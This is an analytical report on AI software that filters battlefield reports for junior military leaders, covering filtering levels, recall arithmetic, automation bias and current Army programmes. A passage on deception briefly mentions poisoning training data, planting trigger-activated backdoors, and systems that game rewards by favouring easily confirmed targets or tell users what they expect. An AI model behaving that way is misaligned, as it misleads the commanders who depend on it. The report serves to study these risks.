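# AI filtering of intelligence for junior military leaders: how much is safe

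## What does an AI filter do for a platoon or company commander?

An AI filter is software that determines which battlefield reports a leader sees, in what order and in what form. It is a type of decision support system, which informs or advises a person who still makes the decision. Armies want such filters because drones, ground sensors and digital radios produce more reports than anyone can read during a fight. Most filters now on trial serve headquarters, where officers can compare the output with other sources and argue about it. A junior leader, who leads a squad, platoon or company, has little or no staff to do that and may have a minute to act on what the screen shows.

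### Who junior leaders are and how reports reach them

A US infantry rifle squad has nine soldiers, a squad leader and two fire teams of four. The organisation described in the U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) and a unit's web page, *1st platoon*, adds up to a platoon of 39, with three rifle squads, a weapons squad of nine with machine guns and Javelin anti-tank missiles, and a headquarters of three. A rifle company has three such platoons (117 soldiers), plus its own headquarters, a mortar section and a small drone team. The manual has a newer version, from June 2025, according to Battle Order's *ATP 3-21.8 Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*, so details may have changed. Usually a staff sergeant leads the squad, a lieutenant the platoon and a captain the company.

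The platoon headquarters consists only of the lieutenant, a platoon sergeant and a radio operator. With help from the other two, the lieutenant moves the squads, plans the fire of every weapon, requests support, sends accurate reports upward and tries to think one move ahead.

Squad leaders send the platoon commander their status and what they have observed, often as a spot report, a short message about something seen or heard on the battlefield. The company sends down orders, warnings and whatever intelligence the battalion above it has released. Neighbouring platoons pass on what they notice across the boundary. Much of this still arrives by voice over the radio, but a growing share comes as text and symbols on a digital map.

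### People filtered first

Lieutenants have rarely received unfiltered reports. The platoon sergeant, the platoon's most experienced noncommissioned officer, updates the leader on what the U.S. Army calls "appropriate reports" and forwards what higher headquarters needs. The sergeant decides which reports are appropriate. The sergeant also takes the squads' administrative, supply and maintenance reports, so the lieutenant has far fewer to handle.

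*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, distinguishes four levels of meaning. Processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgment turns knowledge into understanding. A heat signature on a sensor is data. The same signature on a map, with a time beside it, is information. Knowledge is recognizing that it probably belongs to the vehicle leading the enemy's column, and understanding is realizing that the platoon therefore has about twenty minutes. A battalion has an intelligence staff to do the first steps, but in a platoon the lieutenant does most of them alone, often while walking.

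Commanders steer the staff's work by stating in advance what they need to know, in the form of commander's critical information requirements. Marine Corps University's *2-31 CCIRs* teaches officers that the staff may recommend these requirements, but only the commander can approve them. One type, the priority intelligence requirement, must bear on a decision that critically affects the mission's success, according to the university's *2-32 Info Reqmnts*. "Will enemy armour use the east road before dark?" would qualify if the answer determines where the anti-tank missiles go.

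An AI filter depends on something similar, because somebody has to specify what is important, either in a list or through the examples engineers use to train the software. A list covers only what its writer thought to ask. The U.S. Army's discussion of intuitive decisions quotes the psychologist Gary Klein, who observed that people often can't describe what they noticed when they recognised a pattern. A leader who can't name a cue can't put it on the list, and software that works from the list will rank that cue low. A staff officer working strictly from the list would make the same mistake, but a good sergeant might not.

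A lieutenant can also ask the sergeant "anything else?", and the sergeant is in the same place and hears the same engines. But sergeants tire, mishear and forget, and a battalion staff can delay a report by an hour. A fair test would compare a leader using an AI filter with one relying on tired human helpers, not with one who has calmly read everything.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) makes the best case for more filtering. It proposes that abundant detail flow up from the field and only short, selected guidance flow back down, with AI doing the selecting. Its main support is work by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, two researchers in organisational communication, who found that decision quality rises with the amount of information up to a point and then falls. If that holds for a platoon, some reports have to be dropped,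 but the finding doesn't show which ones, or whether software or a sergeant should drop them.

### Five degrees of filtering

Suppose a lieutenant's platoon holds a road junction. Her company commander has told her to expect an enemy armoured vehicle before dark, probably from the east, and she has put both Javelin teams on the east road. The vehicle is actually coming from the north. Over the next twenty minutes, her device receives forty messages. One is a drone's detection of a possible vehicle to the east. Another is a spot report from the neighbouring platoon, which has heard a tracked engine behind a wood to the north but seen nothing. The rest concern ammunition, water, radio checks and the positions of friendly troops.

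Software can process those forty messages for her at five levels, each leaving her less control than the one before. This is a working scale, not doctrine, and it overlaps with the four-stage model of automation that human-factors researchers use.

*Ordering* keeps all forty messages and sorts them. The drone detection goes to the top. The noise report, which has no sighting or picture attached, is thirty-first, but she can still scroll down to it.

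With *highlighting*, the messages stay in order of arrival, and the software puts a red border around those it scores as important. The noise report is still visible but has no border.

*Condensing* replaces the forty messages with a line or two: possible enemy vehicle in the area, east the most likely approach, supplies adequate. This summary includes the noise report but omits the direction of the noise. The wording doesn't show that anything is missing, so she would have to open the originals to find the omission, if the designers gave her a way to do so.

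*Withholding* means messages below some score never reach her. The noise report scores low, so it stays on a server, and her screen looks the same as it would if the north were quiet.

When the software *recommends*, it gives the commander a course of action, such as keeping both Javelin teams on the east road. It has already weighed the reports, and she can accept the advice without reading any of them.

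The order is only roughly right, because real products combine degrees and a recommendation usually rests on earlier sorting and discarding. A report ranked thirty-first on a phone screen is effectively withheld from a commander who has ten seconds to look. A recommendation shown beside the full list of reports may leave her more control than a threshold that removes reports without telling her. The scale does reflect how much work she has to do to get the noise report back. Under ordering, she only has to scroll. Under condensing, she has to suspect that the summary left something out. Under withholding, she has to make a radio call that she has no reason to make.

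We can judge a withholding filter by its recall, the share of important messages it lets through, and its false alarm rate, the share of unimportant messages it lets through. Suppose four of the forty messages matter, and the filter passes three of them along with nine of the other thirty-six. Its recall is 75 per cent and its false alarm rate is 25 per cent. She reads twelve messages instead of forty, but if the important message the filter withheld is the noise report, the platoon still has its missiles on the wrong road.

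### What can go wrong in the leader's head

Most research on such failures uses the term situational awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 model, the most cited, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. The lieutenant reaches the first level when she learns of engine noise to the north, the second when she connects the noise with the vehicle she has been expecting, and the third when she works out that the vehicle will arrive before a Javelin team can move. If the filter withholds the report, she doesn't reach the first level. If it condenses reports, it does part of the second level for her, and if it recommends an action, she can skip all three.

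In US Army doctrine, situational understanding requires more than situational awareness. The Army defines it as "the product of applying analysis and judgment to relevant information" to determine how the parts of a situation relate. Its platoon manual makes awareness the platoon leader's duty, but requires understanding only "to the degree possible". That standard is realistic for someone under fire, and it leaves room for an AI filter to help by supplying relevant information. By the Army's definition, though, software can't supply the understanding itself, because understanding involves applying judgment. A lieutenant who reads a correct summary and follows a correct recommendation may get a good outcome with very little situational understanding. She will discover this when the enemy does something the summary left out.

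The remaining terms describe how people behave around machines that are usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output in place of one's own search and checking. Matei and Reed, who favour more AI in command, concede the danger and note that people overtrust an AI especially once it has proved reliable. The bias produces two kinds of error:

- An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no notice. The lieutenant leaves the north uncovered because her screen shows nothing there.
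- An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. The software recommends sending her reserve squad to the east road as well, and she sends it, although a call to the neighbouring platoon would have told her otherwise.

Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. But a leader who rarely checks a nearly perfect system may be using her attention sensibly. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. For example, a lieutenant might chase one false alarm and ignore the drone detections from then on.

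Calibrated trust lies between the two faults and matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. A filter might catch nearly every vehicle on open ground in daylight and miss half of them in a wood at night. Any fixed level of trust would then be wrong in at least one of those places, even if it fit the filter's average performance. To calibrate her trust, the lieutenant needs to know which conditions she is in and how well the filter works in each, and a bare list of alerts doesn't include either.

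Deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine, is a slower kind of harm. It only affects people who once had the skill. A new lieutenant who has used a filter since her first exercise may never have learned to sort reports herself, and that problem needs a different remedy.

### What armies had in use or on trial in 2025 and 2026

A junior leader would see an AI filter's output on a tool that already exists, the Android Team Awareness Kit (ATAK). ATAK, also called the Android Tactical Assault Kit, is a digital map for Android devices. A picture in the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) shows a platoon leader and a staff sergeant reading information on ATAK while hiding during an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in January 2026. They were using it with a small drone for a screening operation, which means watching for the enemy and reporting.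 The picture is good evidence that the map has reached platoon leaders, but it doesn't show that software was choosing what they saw.

Project Odin, a set of applications from an Army research centre, comes closer to a filter. *Army researchers turn battlefield data into decision dominance tool for NGC2* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes how the applications run on ATAK and similar platforms, monitor live data feeds, unit locations, fuel, ammunition, weather and terrain, and use this information to predict what the enemy will do. On the scale above, that is condensing. Another component, which generates courses of action and so counts as recommending, was still in research and development in July 2025. Lafontaine, writing for the centre's own public affairs office, sometimes refers to soldiers in general but presents Odin mainly as a tool for commanders and their staffs, and does not mention platoon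 leaders. The project's leader claims that Odin cuts the processing of battlefield information "to a fraction of the time", but the article gives no measurement. Extending Odin to platoons would be technically easy, since the applications run on the same map that a platoon leader carries.

The largest programme is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces the Army's separate systems for artillery, supply, airspace and other functions with applications that draw on one shared pool of data. Two divisions have tried it since 2025, the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and the 25th in Hawaii. *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions* (Smith, 2026), citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports that in May 2026 the 4th was testing the whole system and the 25th was testing the data layer.

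At the end of 2025, there were "no algorithms in foxholes – yet" in the Army's NGC2, according to *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). In the 4th Division's exercises, models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. AI could also help staffs sort data from their many systems. The Army did not yet know what a company or smaller unit needed, and hoped the exercises would help it find out.

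By the summer of 2026, the Army's language had changed. DVIDS's *Army leaders*, a release on the US military's media service, claims that NGC2 lets every echelon "from Soldier to Corps" run modern applications and AI. The occasion was a division-scale test at Fort Irwin, California, in July, after which the Army declared the system ready to spread across the force. The commander of the 4th Division was more guarded, calling it "functional but not optimized". The release names no application that sorts reports for a platoon leader, so the claim is better read as describing what the network can carry than what lieutenants already have.

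In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million for one year to build more applications, and it was delivering the software to I Corps, the headquarters for forces in the Indo-Pacific (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The Army would like to have NGC2 across I Corps by the end of fiscal 2027, but the corps commander told reporters that the pace depends on resources outside his control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Beyond that, Smith describes a plan to supply all 11 divisions within the Army's five-year budget window, at two or three a year.

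An AI filter can affect what a platoon leader in one of these divisions sees even if she doesn't use one herself. Suppose the model at division does not nominate the vehicle behind the wood, and the staff passes down only what the model nominates. The vehicle is then left out several headquarters above her, and nothing on her map shows that it is missing. Nobody has reported such a case from the exercises, but the layout makes it possible, so asking which software runs on her phone is not enough.

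The AI sits so high partly because of limited computing power. An Army project manager told Heininger that storage and computing hardly constrain AI at the strategic level, but that the foxhole is "an entirely different story". A pilot scheme in the Pacific aims to bring more computing to lower echelons. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes how Bala Selvam, the chief technical officer of the US special operations command there, is working with Amazon's cloud business on small computing nodes that need less power and that the builders hope will be harder to target. Each would support a battalion, while the older nodes were meant to cover a division of 20,000 or more. The exact echelon is unclear, because the article puts a battalion at "a few thousand troops", which is nearer to a brigade, and later calls the nodes brigade-sized. Either way,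 the nodes sit above the company, and platoons would get the results only over whatever link they still have.

Two other American experiments show how loosely people use the phrase "AI for soldiers". COA-GPT, which the Army tried at Fort Irwin in July 2026, generates and compares courses of action. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says that it serves planning staffs and that its developers hope to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. VictorBot, a prototype chatbot, is meant for ordinary soldiers. The News' *AI on the battlefield*, relaying a Wired interview, says it answers technical questions, such as how to configure electronic warfare equipment, and cites posts by other soldiers. It condenses lessons from past operations and does not process live reports, so it isn't the kind of AI filter that matters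 to the lieutenant at the junction.

Ukraine has gone furthest in using such systems in war. Its DELTA system began as a digital map and now serves the entire Ukrainian military, according to Matei and Reed. Within DELTA, the Avengers application detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and the Vezha platform processes drone footage for analysts. Ukraine's defence AI chief expects the advantage to go to whichever side's system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). His forecast concerns the recommending end of the scale.

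Matei and Reed open with a scene near Bakhmut in which a Ukrainian captain sees a clean display, gets the single alert that matters and calls in a strike. It is the most vivid example in this literature of a leader helped by filtering, but the captain is a brigade-level intelligence officer whose whole job is to study that display. For platoon leaders, Matei and Reed ask the reader to "imagine" computer vision that analyses the terrain in real time.

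The targeting systems that journalists have reported from Gaza and from the US war on Iran serve headquarters and produce lists of things to strike. A platoon leader needs a filter to learn what is about to happen to her platoon, and she has no staff to question its output. The record of those targeting systems, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about a platoon leader's filter.

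## What does filtering save a leader, and what does it miss?

An AI filter mainly saves reading time, and a unit can have a lot to read. In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division spent ten days fighting a simulated enemy at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The brigade's drones generated over 25,000 spot reports, and its staff processed all of them with AI. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the exercise to reporters two months later, and *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) is the transcript.

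At that rate a new report arrives every 35 seconds, day and night. Someone who spent 15 seconds on each would read for more than ten hours a day. A brigade can split that work among an intelligence section, but the lieutenant at the road junction can't. Although only a small part of a brigade's traffic concerns her platoon, she has only minutes to spend on reports.

### What the brigade at Fort Polk gained

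Each of Bell's staff sections built its own bot from a large language model and trained it on Army doctrine and the brigade's own procedures and formats. The intelligence section's bot took in the spot reports and helped the staff make sense of them. Further forward, automatic target recognition on the medium-range reconnaissance drones picked out possible targets during the flight. The battalions sometimes fired a round less than a minute after identifying a target.

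The largest gain Bell described was earlier orders. At Fort Polk a brigade usually publishes its defensive order at about the time the opposing force sends out its scouts, which leaves the battalions struggling to plan and dig. Bell's brigade finished its order 72 hours ahead of time. (Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* credits the battalions with the 72 hours, but in the transcript Bell is talking about the brigade's order.) The battalions put in every obstacle they had planned, rehearsed, and then added more, and the defence held. Extra days to dig and rehearse are probably worth more to a platoon leader than anything on a screen.

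But the 72 hours are weak evidence for filtering. Bell credits them to faster mission analysis and order writing, and never says that sorting the spot reports produced them. A staff that read its reports by hand and used AI only for those two tasks might have gained most of the same time. Nobody ran that comparison, and no similar brigade without AI fought the same battle. Bell's brigade also had more than 500 drones, new jamming equipment and command posts that emitted so little radio signal that the enemy never found them, so the AI doesn't account for everything that went well.

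The transcript also contains no count of missed reports. Bell said that the bot helped the brigade respond faster than its opponent, but he was judging his own unit. He deserves some trust because he volunteered that the tools were no use to him for some tasks, including courses of action. Still, a commander notices the reports that reach him and may not know about the ones the bot missed. A training centre would be a good place to count those, since the opposing force knows where its own vehicles were.

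Bell kept the language models on the staffs and asked the individual rifleman to be a good rifleman. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI "where we could control it". The rotation therefore shows what filtering might do for an intelligence section with several trained people handling the output, but it did not test a filter on a lieutenant's phone.

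One good argument for trying AI filtering is that a company commander may not have time to read every report. To avoid detection, Bell's companies stayed off the radio for four to eight hours at a time and rejoined the network just before they attacked. In six hours, the whole brigade would collect about 625 spot reports, most of them irrelevant to any one company. A captain with five minutes before an assault can read perhaps twenty, so somebody or something has to choose which ones.

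### The overload argument

What people miss without filtering strengthens the case for it. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) reconstructs an operation by a 12-member American Special Forces team in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, that began early on 21 February 2010. A Predator drone crew at an Air Force base in Nevada watched the area by video. The Special Forces team mistook a convoy of civilian vehicles for a Taliban force trying to outflank them, and American helicopters attacked the convoy, killing as many as 23 people.

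Before an airstrike killed Afghan civilians in February 2010, someone had seen two children among the vehicles. Military investigators found that the Predator operators had "ignored or downplayed" signs of who was in the convoy (Gisick, 2010). They also called the operators' reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (*Drone Operators Blamed In Airstrike That Killed Afghan Civilians In February*, 2010). *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reports that, the following January, Air Force and Army officials named information overload as an underlying cause.

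In this story the drone crew did the filtering, not an AI. The team on the ground depended on what the crew chose to pass on, much as the lieutenant depends on her screen, and the crew left out the most important fact.

Whether software would have helped depends on why the crew failed. If they had more video and messages than they could follow, a program that flagged every mention of a child might have saved those people. But the overload explanation came later, from the services involved, and it reflects better on their people than the investigators' wording does. The investigators' word "downplayed" also suggests a different failure, because a person has to notice something before playing it down. A crew that expects fighters may discount whatever doesn't fit. If engineers then train a filter on the reports that such crews marked as important, it will learn to discount the same things.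 Both explanations may be partly true, and the published summaries don't show how much weight each deserves.

Another strike shows the same gap, and overload isn't needed to explain it. An analyst in Indiana had doubts about the direction of gunfire near a Marine convoy. A trainee on the drone's intelligence team asked him to "double check" his coordinates and did not pass the information to the crew. The pilot fired without knowing of the doubt, and the missile killed a Marine named Smith and another man named Rast, in what the Press Herald calls the first known friendly-fire deaths from a drone attack. The trainee had in effect withheld a report, probably for a sensible reason.

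People's recall is therefore also below 100 per cent. Nobody measured it for either strike, so we can't tell from them whether current software would miss less.

Militaries wanted help filtering intelligence long before language models. *Military Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*, a New York Times report from the month before Uruzgan, said the Air Force was adding 2,500 analysts and installing a $500 million computer system to send automatic alerts with video highlights. It quotes General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, who hoped automation would "provide a cue" so that his people could use their time better. With this kind of highlighting, the analyst still has the full video.

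More recent tools may offer something that extra analysts wouldn't. At Dynamic Front, a US Army and NATO exercise in Europe, troops used a homegrown AI system to sort their data. *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data* reports that the system was useful less for its speed than for keeping track of context and patterns that people couldn't remember. If that is right, a filter could connect an engine noise at noon with track marks at four o'clock, which two sergeants on different shifts might never do. The Army made this claim without a measurement to support it.

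A leader who waits for complete information may also decide too late. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule that General Colin Powell made famous: a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the information to decide, and a decision taken after 70 per cent is likely to come too late. The percentages are rough, since nobody knows what 100 per cent would be, but the rule still helps explain why a leader might reasonably accept missing some reports to decide sooner.

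Filtering is safer under two conditions, and a platoon may have neither. The first is that someone else still reviews the unfiltered information. In the Bakhmut scene from Matei and Reed, analysts at headquarters keep working through the full battlefield picture and may catch something the captain's filter drops. The second is that the leader and the staff keep the time they save. Probasco and colleagues warn that armies may respond to faster tools by cutting people or demanding more decisions. A battalion that fields a filter and then removes the sergeant who used to read everything loses the time it saved and its best chance of noticing what the filter missed.

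### How much of the data should a commander see?

A NATO white paper illustrates the overload argument with the figure that a commander sees 0.006 per cent of the data, or about one part in 17,000. This is less alarming than it sounds because the figure counts bytes, which are a very poor measure of meaning.

Suppose a drone sends video at four megabits per second. One hour of flight produces 1.8 gigabytes, and 0.006 per cent of that is 108 kilobytes, or about 18,000 words of plain text. That would be too much for a commander to read, since every hour that one drone flies would require 72 minutes of steady reading.

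The neighbouring platoon reports hearing a tracked engine behind the wood to the north but seeing nothing. That message takes about 60 bytes, roughly three millionths of one per cent of the drone's hour of video, but it matters more to the lieutenant than all the video of the empty east road. If she saw 99.99 per cent of the bytes but not this message, she could place her missiles wrongly.

Overload is a real problem, and JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, calls cognitive overload a critical risk as data saturates the battlefield. A better measure of filtering would be the share of decision-relevant reports that reach the leader in time, or recall within a time limit. This is much harder to produce, because somebody first has to establish which reports were relevant.

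### A worked example with rare important reports

To make use of recall and the false alarm rate, a leader also needs the base rate, which is the share of all reports that matter. The example below uses Fort Polk's average of 2,500 reports a day, and all its other numbers are assumptions. Suppose 25 of the 2,500 reports matter, a base rate of 1 per cent.

The first filter has a recall of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. Each day it lets through an average of 23.75 of the 25 important reports and 49.5 of the other 2,475. The leader reads about 73 reports instead of 2,500 and misses an average of 1.25 important ones.

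Suppose engineers lower the threshold, giving a second filter with 99 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false alarm rate. It would show about 272 reports a day and miss one important report every four days. The last two rows of the table apply the first filter to different days.

| Assumed filter | Assumed important reports that day | Reports shown | Important reports missed | Share of shown reports that matter |
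|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 2% false alarms | 25 | 73 | 1.25 | 32% |
| 99% recall, 10% false alarms | 25 | 272 | 0.25 | 9% |
| 95% recall, 2% false alarms | 5 | 55 | 0.25 | 9% |
| 95% recall, 2% false alarms | 250 | 283 | 12.5 | 84% |

The case for filtering is strong. A leader who has time to read 73 of the 2,500 reports and picks them at random will find, on average, fewer than one of the 25 important ones. With the first filter, she would find nearly 24 by reading the same number. A good sergeant would choose far better than at random, but he couldn't read all 2,500 reports either.

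The choice between the two filters depends on who is reading. The second catches one more important report a day but adds 199 reports to read, which takes about 50 minutes at 15 seconds each. An intelligence section should usually accept the extra reading. For a platoon leader, the second filter may be worse, even though its recall is higher. If she gets through only 73 of its 272 reports, and they come in no useful order, she will see six or seven of the important ones and miss the rest, even though the software passed them.

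The base rate also distorts a leader's impression of how good her filter is. On a quiet day with five important reports, more than nine in ten of the messages she sees are worthless, and she may decide that the software is poor. On a day of heavy fighting with 250 important reports, 84 per cent of what the same software shows her matters, so it looks superb even though it is dropping a dozen important reports.

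A supplier's claim of high accuracy doesn't help her much. Accuracy is the share of all reports that the filter sorts correctly. The first filter scores 98 per cent, but software that withheld everything would score 99 per cent, because 99 per cent of the reports don't matter. A buyer should ask for recall and the false alarm rate separately, measured in conditions like those the unit will fight in. In its March 2026 handbook on military AI, JAPCC asks for "meaningful operational metrics", and for a filter these two would be the minimum.

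### Why the leader can't check the filter herself

A leader who occasionally checks a random sample of the withheld reports is unlikely to find one that matters. On an average day the first filter withholds about 2,427 reports, of which 1.25 matter, or roughly one in 1,940. If p is that proportion, the chance of finding at least one missed report among n randomly chosen ones is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 reports, which would take her 25 minutes, the chance is about 5 per cent.

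To have a 95 per cent chance, she would need to read about 5,800 withheld reports, which is more than the filter withholds in two days and would take about 24 hours. A leader learns less from checking a better filter. The second filter misses so little that she would need to read about 26,700 reports for the same chance.

A clean sample also gives her false comfort. If the filter's recall is really 90 per cent, it misses twice as many reports as she believes, but a sample of 100 withheld reports would still contain no misses about nine times in ten. She can't distinguish this filter from the one she thinks she has, and after a week of clean samples she will probably stop looking.

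She could do better by reading only the reports that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be more common. This would catch the filter's near misses but not the noise report at the junction, which scored too low. Even if a display showed her the withheld items, she would still have to recognise a single dull message as the important one.

She won't see the problem from her own experience either. Suppose the brigade's 2,500 daily reports are spread evenly over 25 platoons, so that each gets 100 reports a day, one of them important. With the first filter, each platoon would lose one important report every 20 days on average. In two weeks of fighting, about half the platoon leaders would lose none. They would tell a colleague that the filter works, while the brigade as a whole would be losing more than one important report every day. Only someone who collects the records of all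 the platoons can see the problem.

Whoever tests the filter also needs a lot of data. To claim 99 per cent recall with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to run 299 important reports through it without a miss. At 25 important reports a day, this takes 12 days, and somebody independent of the filter has to decide which reports were important. A lieutenant can't do this during a battle and shouldn't have to.

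### What lowers recall in war

The worked example assumes that misses are independent and spread evenly over time. In war they are likely to cluster. If the software handles one kind of enemy vehicle badly, it will miss nearly every report about that vehicle, perhaps twenty in an afternoon after a month without trouble. Average recall could be 95 per cent in either case, but clustered misses are much more dangerous for a platoon facing those vehicles.

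One cause is scarce data. An enemy hides its rarest and most valuable capabilities, so engineers have few examples of them to train on. Probasco and colleagues conclude that in such cases AI is less useful than traditional intelligence analysis, in which people draw on a richer understanding of the context. The filter has therefore been trained on the fewest examples of the reports a leader most needs.

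Even plentiful data can be lopsided. Some units have poor communications and send little, while a single sensor can send many reports from one place. At the junction, a drone over the east road might produce thirty detections while the neighbours send one voice message about the north. A filter that gives more weight to places with many reports will then place the east higher on the screen, even though the thirty detections mostly show where the drone was flying.

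A filter's performance can also decline when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues point out that models which had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits, and that a model trained to recognise flooded buildings in Houston wouldn't necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Operators can sometimes see the decline, but not always. It is especially hard to see in a filter that withholds information, because when recall falls, fewer items appear on the screen, which looks like good news.

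An enemy in war deliberately changes its habits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a system that may do badly against irregular tactics because its developers rewarded it for agreeing with existing doctrine. They also describe a system that learns to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of high-value ones because it was rewarded for confirmation. A filter with the same fault would favour a truck in plain view over an engine behind a wood.

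*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of novelty with a fictional episode. An enemy jams an American unit earlier than the software had calculated was possible. Afterwards, analysts and AI tools search the recorded data and find three abandoned cars that had emitted a low-frequency radio signal about two minutes before the jamming. They look for the same combination elsewhere and find six more. Before the attack, nobody knew that an abandoned car emitting such a signal was worth reporting, so any filter would have ranked it low. The pattern could be found only because the unit had kept the raw data, which is a good reason never to let a filter delete what it withholds.

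An enemy can deceive a filter in two ways. It can try to look unimportant, by moving vehicles singly or at hours the software associates with civilian traffic, or it can try to set off as many alarms as possible. Suppose it uses cheap decoys to create 200 extra reports a day that pass the first filter. The leader now has 273 reports to read, and the share that matter has fallen from 32 per cent to 9 per cent. She will either stop reading carefully or ask for a higher threshold, which lowers recall for real vehicles too.

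People also fall for decoys, but sergeants differ in what makes them suspicious. If a whole division runs the same model, a trick that gets past one platoon's filter will get past all of them. An enemy could find such a trick by trial and error, watching which movements draw fire.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways add methods that require more skill, such as feeding a system false sensor data, corrupting its training data, or planting hidden behaviour that activates only on a particular trigger. Researchers have seen these failures in experiments with advanced models, and the memo describes them as plausible in military use. It is clear enough that deception lowers recall, but neither the memo nor *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* measures by how much, so these sources don't support a percentage.

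### When repetition is information

Removing duplicates seems like the safest kind of filtering, because it spares a busy leader from reading three messages that all report an engine to the north.

A filter that merges three reports of the same engine noise into one can discard evidence, because three people may have heard it independently. Suppose a lieutenant thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an enemy vehicle is coming from the north, and a report of engine noise there is three times as likely if it is. Her starting odds are 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies them by three. One report raises the chance to 25 per cent, a second to 50 and a third to 75. With all three reports, she would move one of her two missile teams from the east road, but if the filter merges them, she stays at 25 per cent and might reasonably leave both teams there.

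It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count copies as separate observations. If the second and third messages are copies of the first, passed along by the company and then the battalion, she has only one observation and 25 per cent is correct. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it can make a rumour look like a well-supported fact. So the filter needs a record of where each message began. Comparing the wording is not enough, because two soldiers who hear the same engine from different hills will send almost the same words.

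Repeated reports also show how a situation is changing. If a leader receives a report of a faint engine noise at two o'clock and another of a slightly louder one at ten past, she can tell that something is approaching. A filter that merges them into "engine noise to the north" leaves out the times and the change in volume, so she knows only that something is there and can't work out when it will arrive.

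Filtering may also make it harder for commanders to understand a situation. McDowell and colleagues, most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, propose that command practices such as repetition, restating ideas and passing the same message in several forms evolved to give people under stress enough understanding and trust to act together. They complain that new technology often replaces these practices. They report no experiment, but they don't oppose the technology, and in the same paper they imagine AI that drafts and revises battle plans almost instantly.

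Combining duplicate reports into one line gives a leader most of the benefit of deleting the extras, without losing what matters in them. Three messages might become "engine noise north, three separate observers, 14:00 to 14:20, getting louder." To do this, the filter has to count sources and keep times, which is harder than deleting whatever looks the same.

### What a summary leaves out

That one line is already a summary. A tester can count the reports that a filter withholds, but a summary may omit just one detail from a report, such as the direction of the engine noise at the junction.

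A tester would measure omissions by listing the important facts in the original reports and counting how many appear in the summary. The accounts of Fort Polk give no such count for the bot that took in the 25,000 reports. Omission rates from news articles or medical notes would apply only partly to spot reports, because a spot report is already a summary and nearly every word in it matters, while a long article has plenty of sentences that can safely be dropped.

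Small losses add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model preserves each important fact with a probability of 97 per cent, and that the lieutenant needs four facts: what the thing is, where it is, when someone noticed it and which way it is moving. If the losses are independent, all four survive in about 89 per cent of summaries. If brigade, battalion and company each summarise the summary they receive, all four reach her in about 69 per cent of cases.

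Filtering may also favor facts that fit what the leader already expects, because language models tend to give people what they expect. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models invented justifications that fitted the user's expectations, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about systems that play down unwelcome estimates. Both concerns are about what a model adds or softens, and neither source measures what it leaves out. But if the same tendency affects summaries, a lieutenant whose orders mention the east will get summaries that dwell on the east. She would have trouble noticing, because a summary that omits one of four facts reads as smoothly as a complete one.

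## What do people stop noticing when a machine directs their attention?

A filter can cause a leader to miss information that it didn't remove. When a machine points people at one thing, they search less for everything else and miss things in plain view. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, students and a few soldiers who used simple displays years before language models were available to sort reports.

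Suppose the software at the road junction only highlights messages. The drone's detection to the east has a red border, and the noise report from the north has none. The lieutenant reads the bordered message first, as she should. She opens the map at the east road, checks the range and works out how long her missile teams need. That takes the minute she had for reading, so she skims the other messages or skips them. Ten minutes later she glances at the screen, sees no new border and concludes that nothing else needs her attention.

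Her last step is the dangerous one because she has read the missing border as a report that the north is empty, when it means that the software scored the noise report low.

### Scouts, tanks and a nuclear device

The experiment closest to a junior leader's situation dates from the 1990s, when the Army was considering helmet displays for infantry. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, seated sixteen people, one at a time, in a small room with hilly terrain projected on its walls, and asked them to act as scouts. Eight were civilian students or staff at the University of Illinois. Of the eight military participants, six worked with the university's officer training corps and two belonged to the National Guard.

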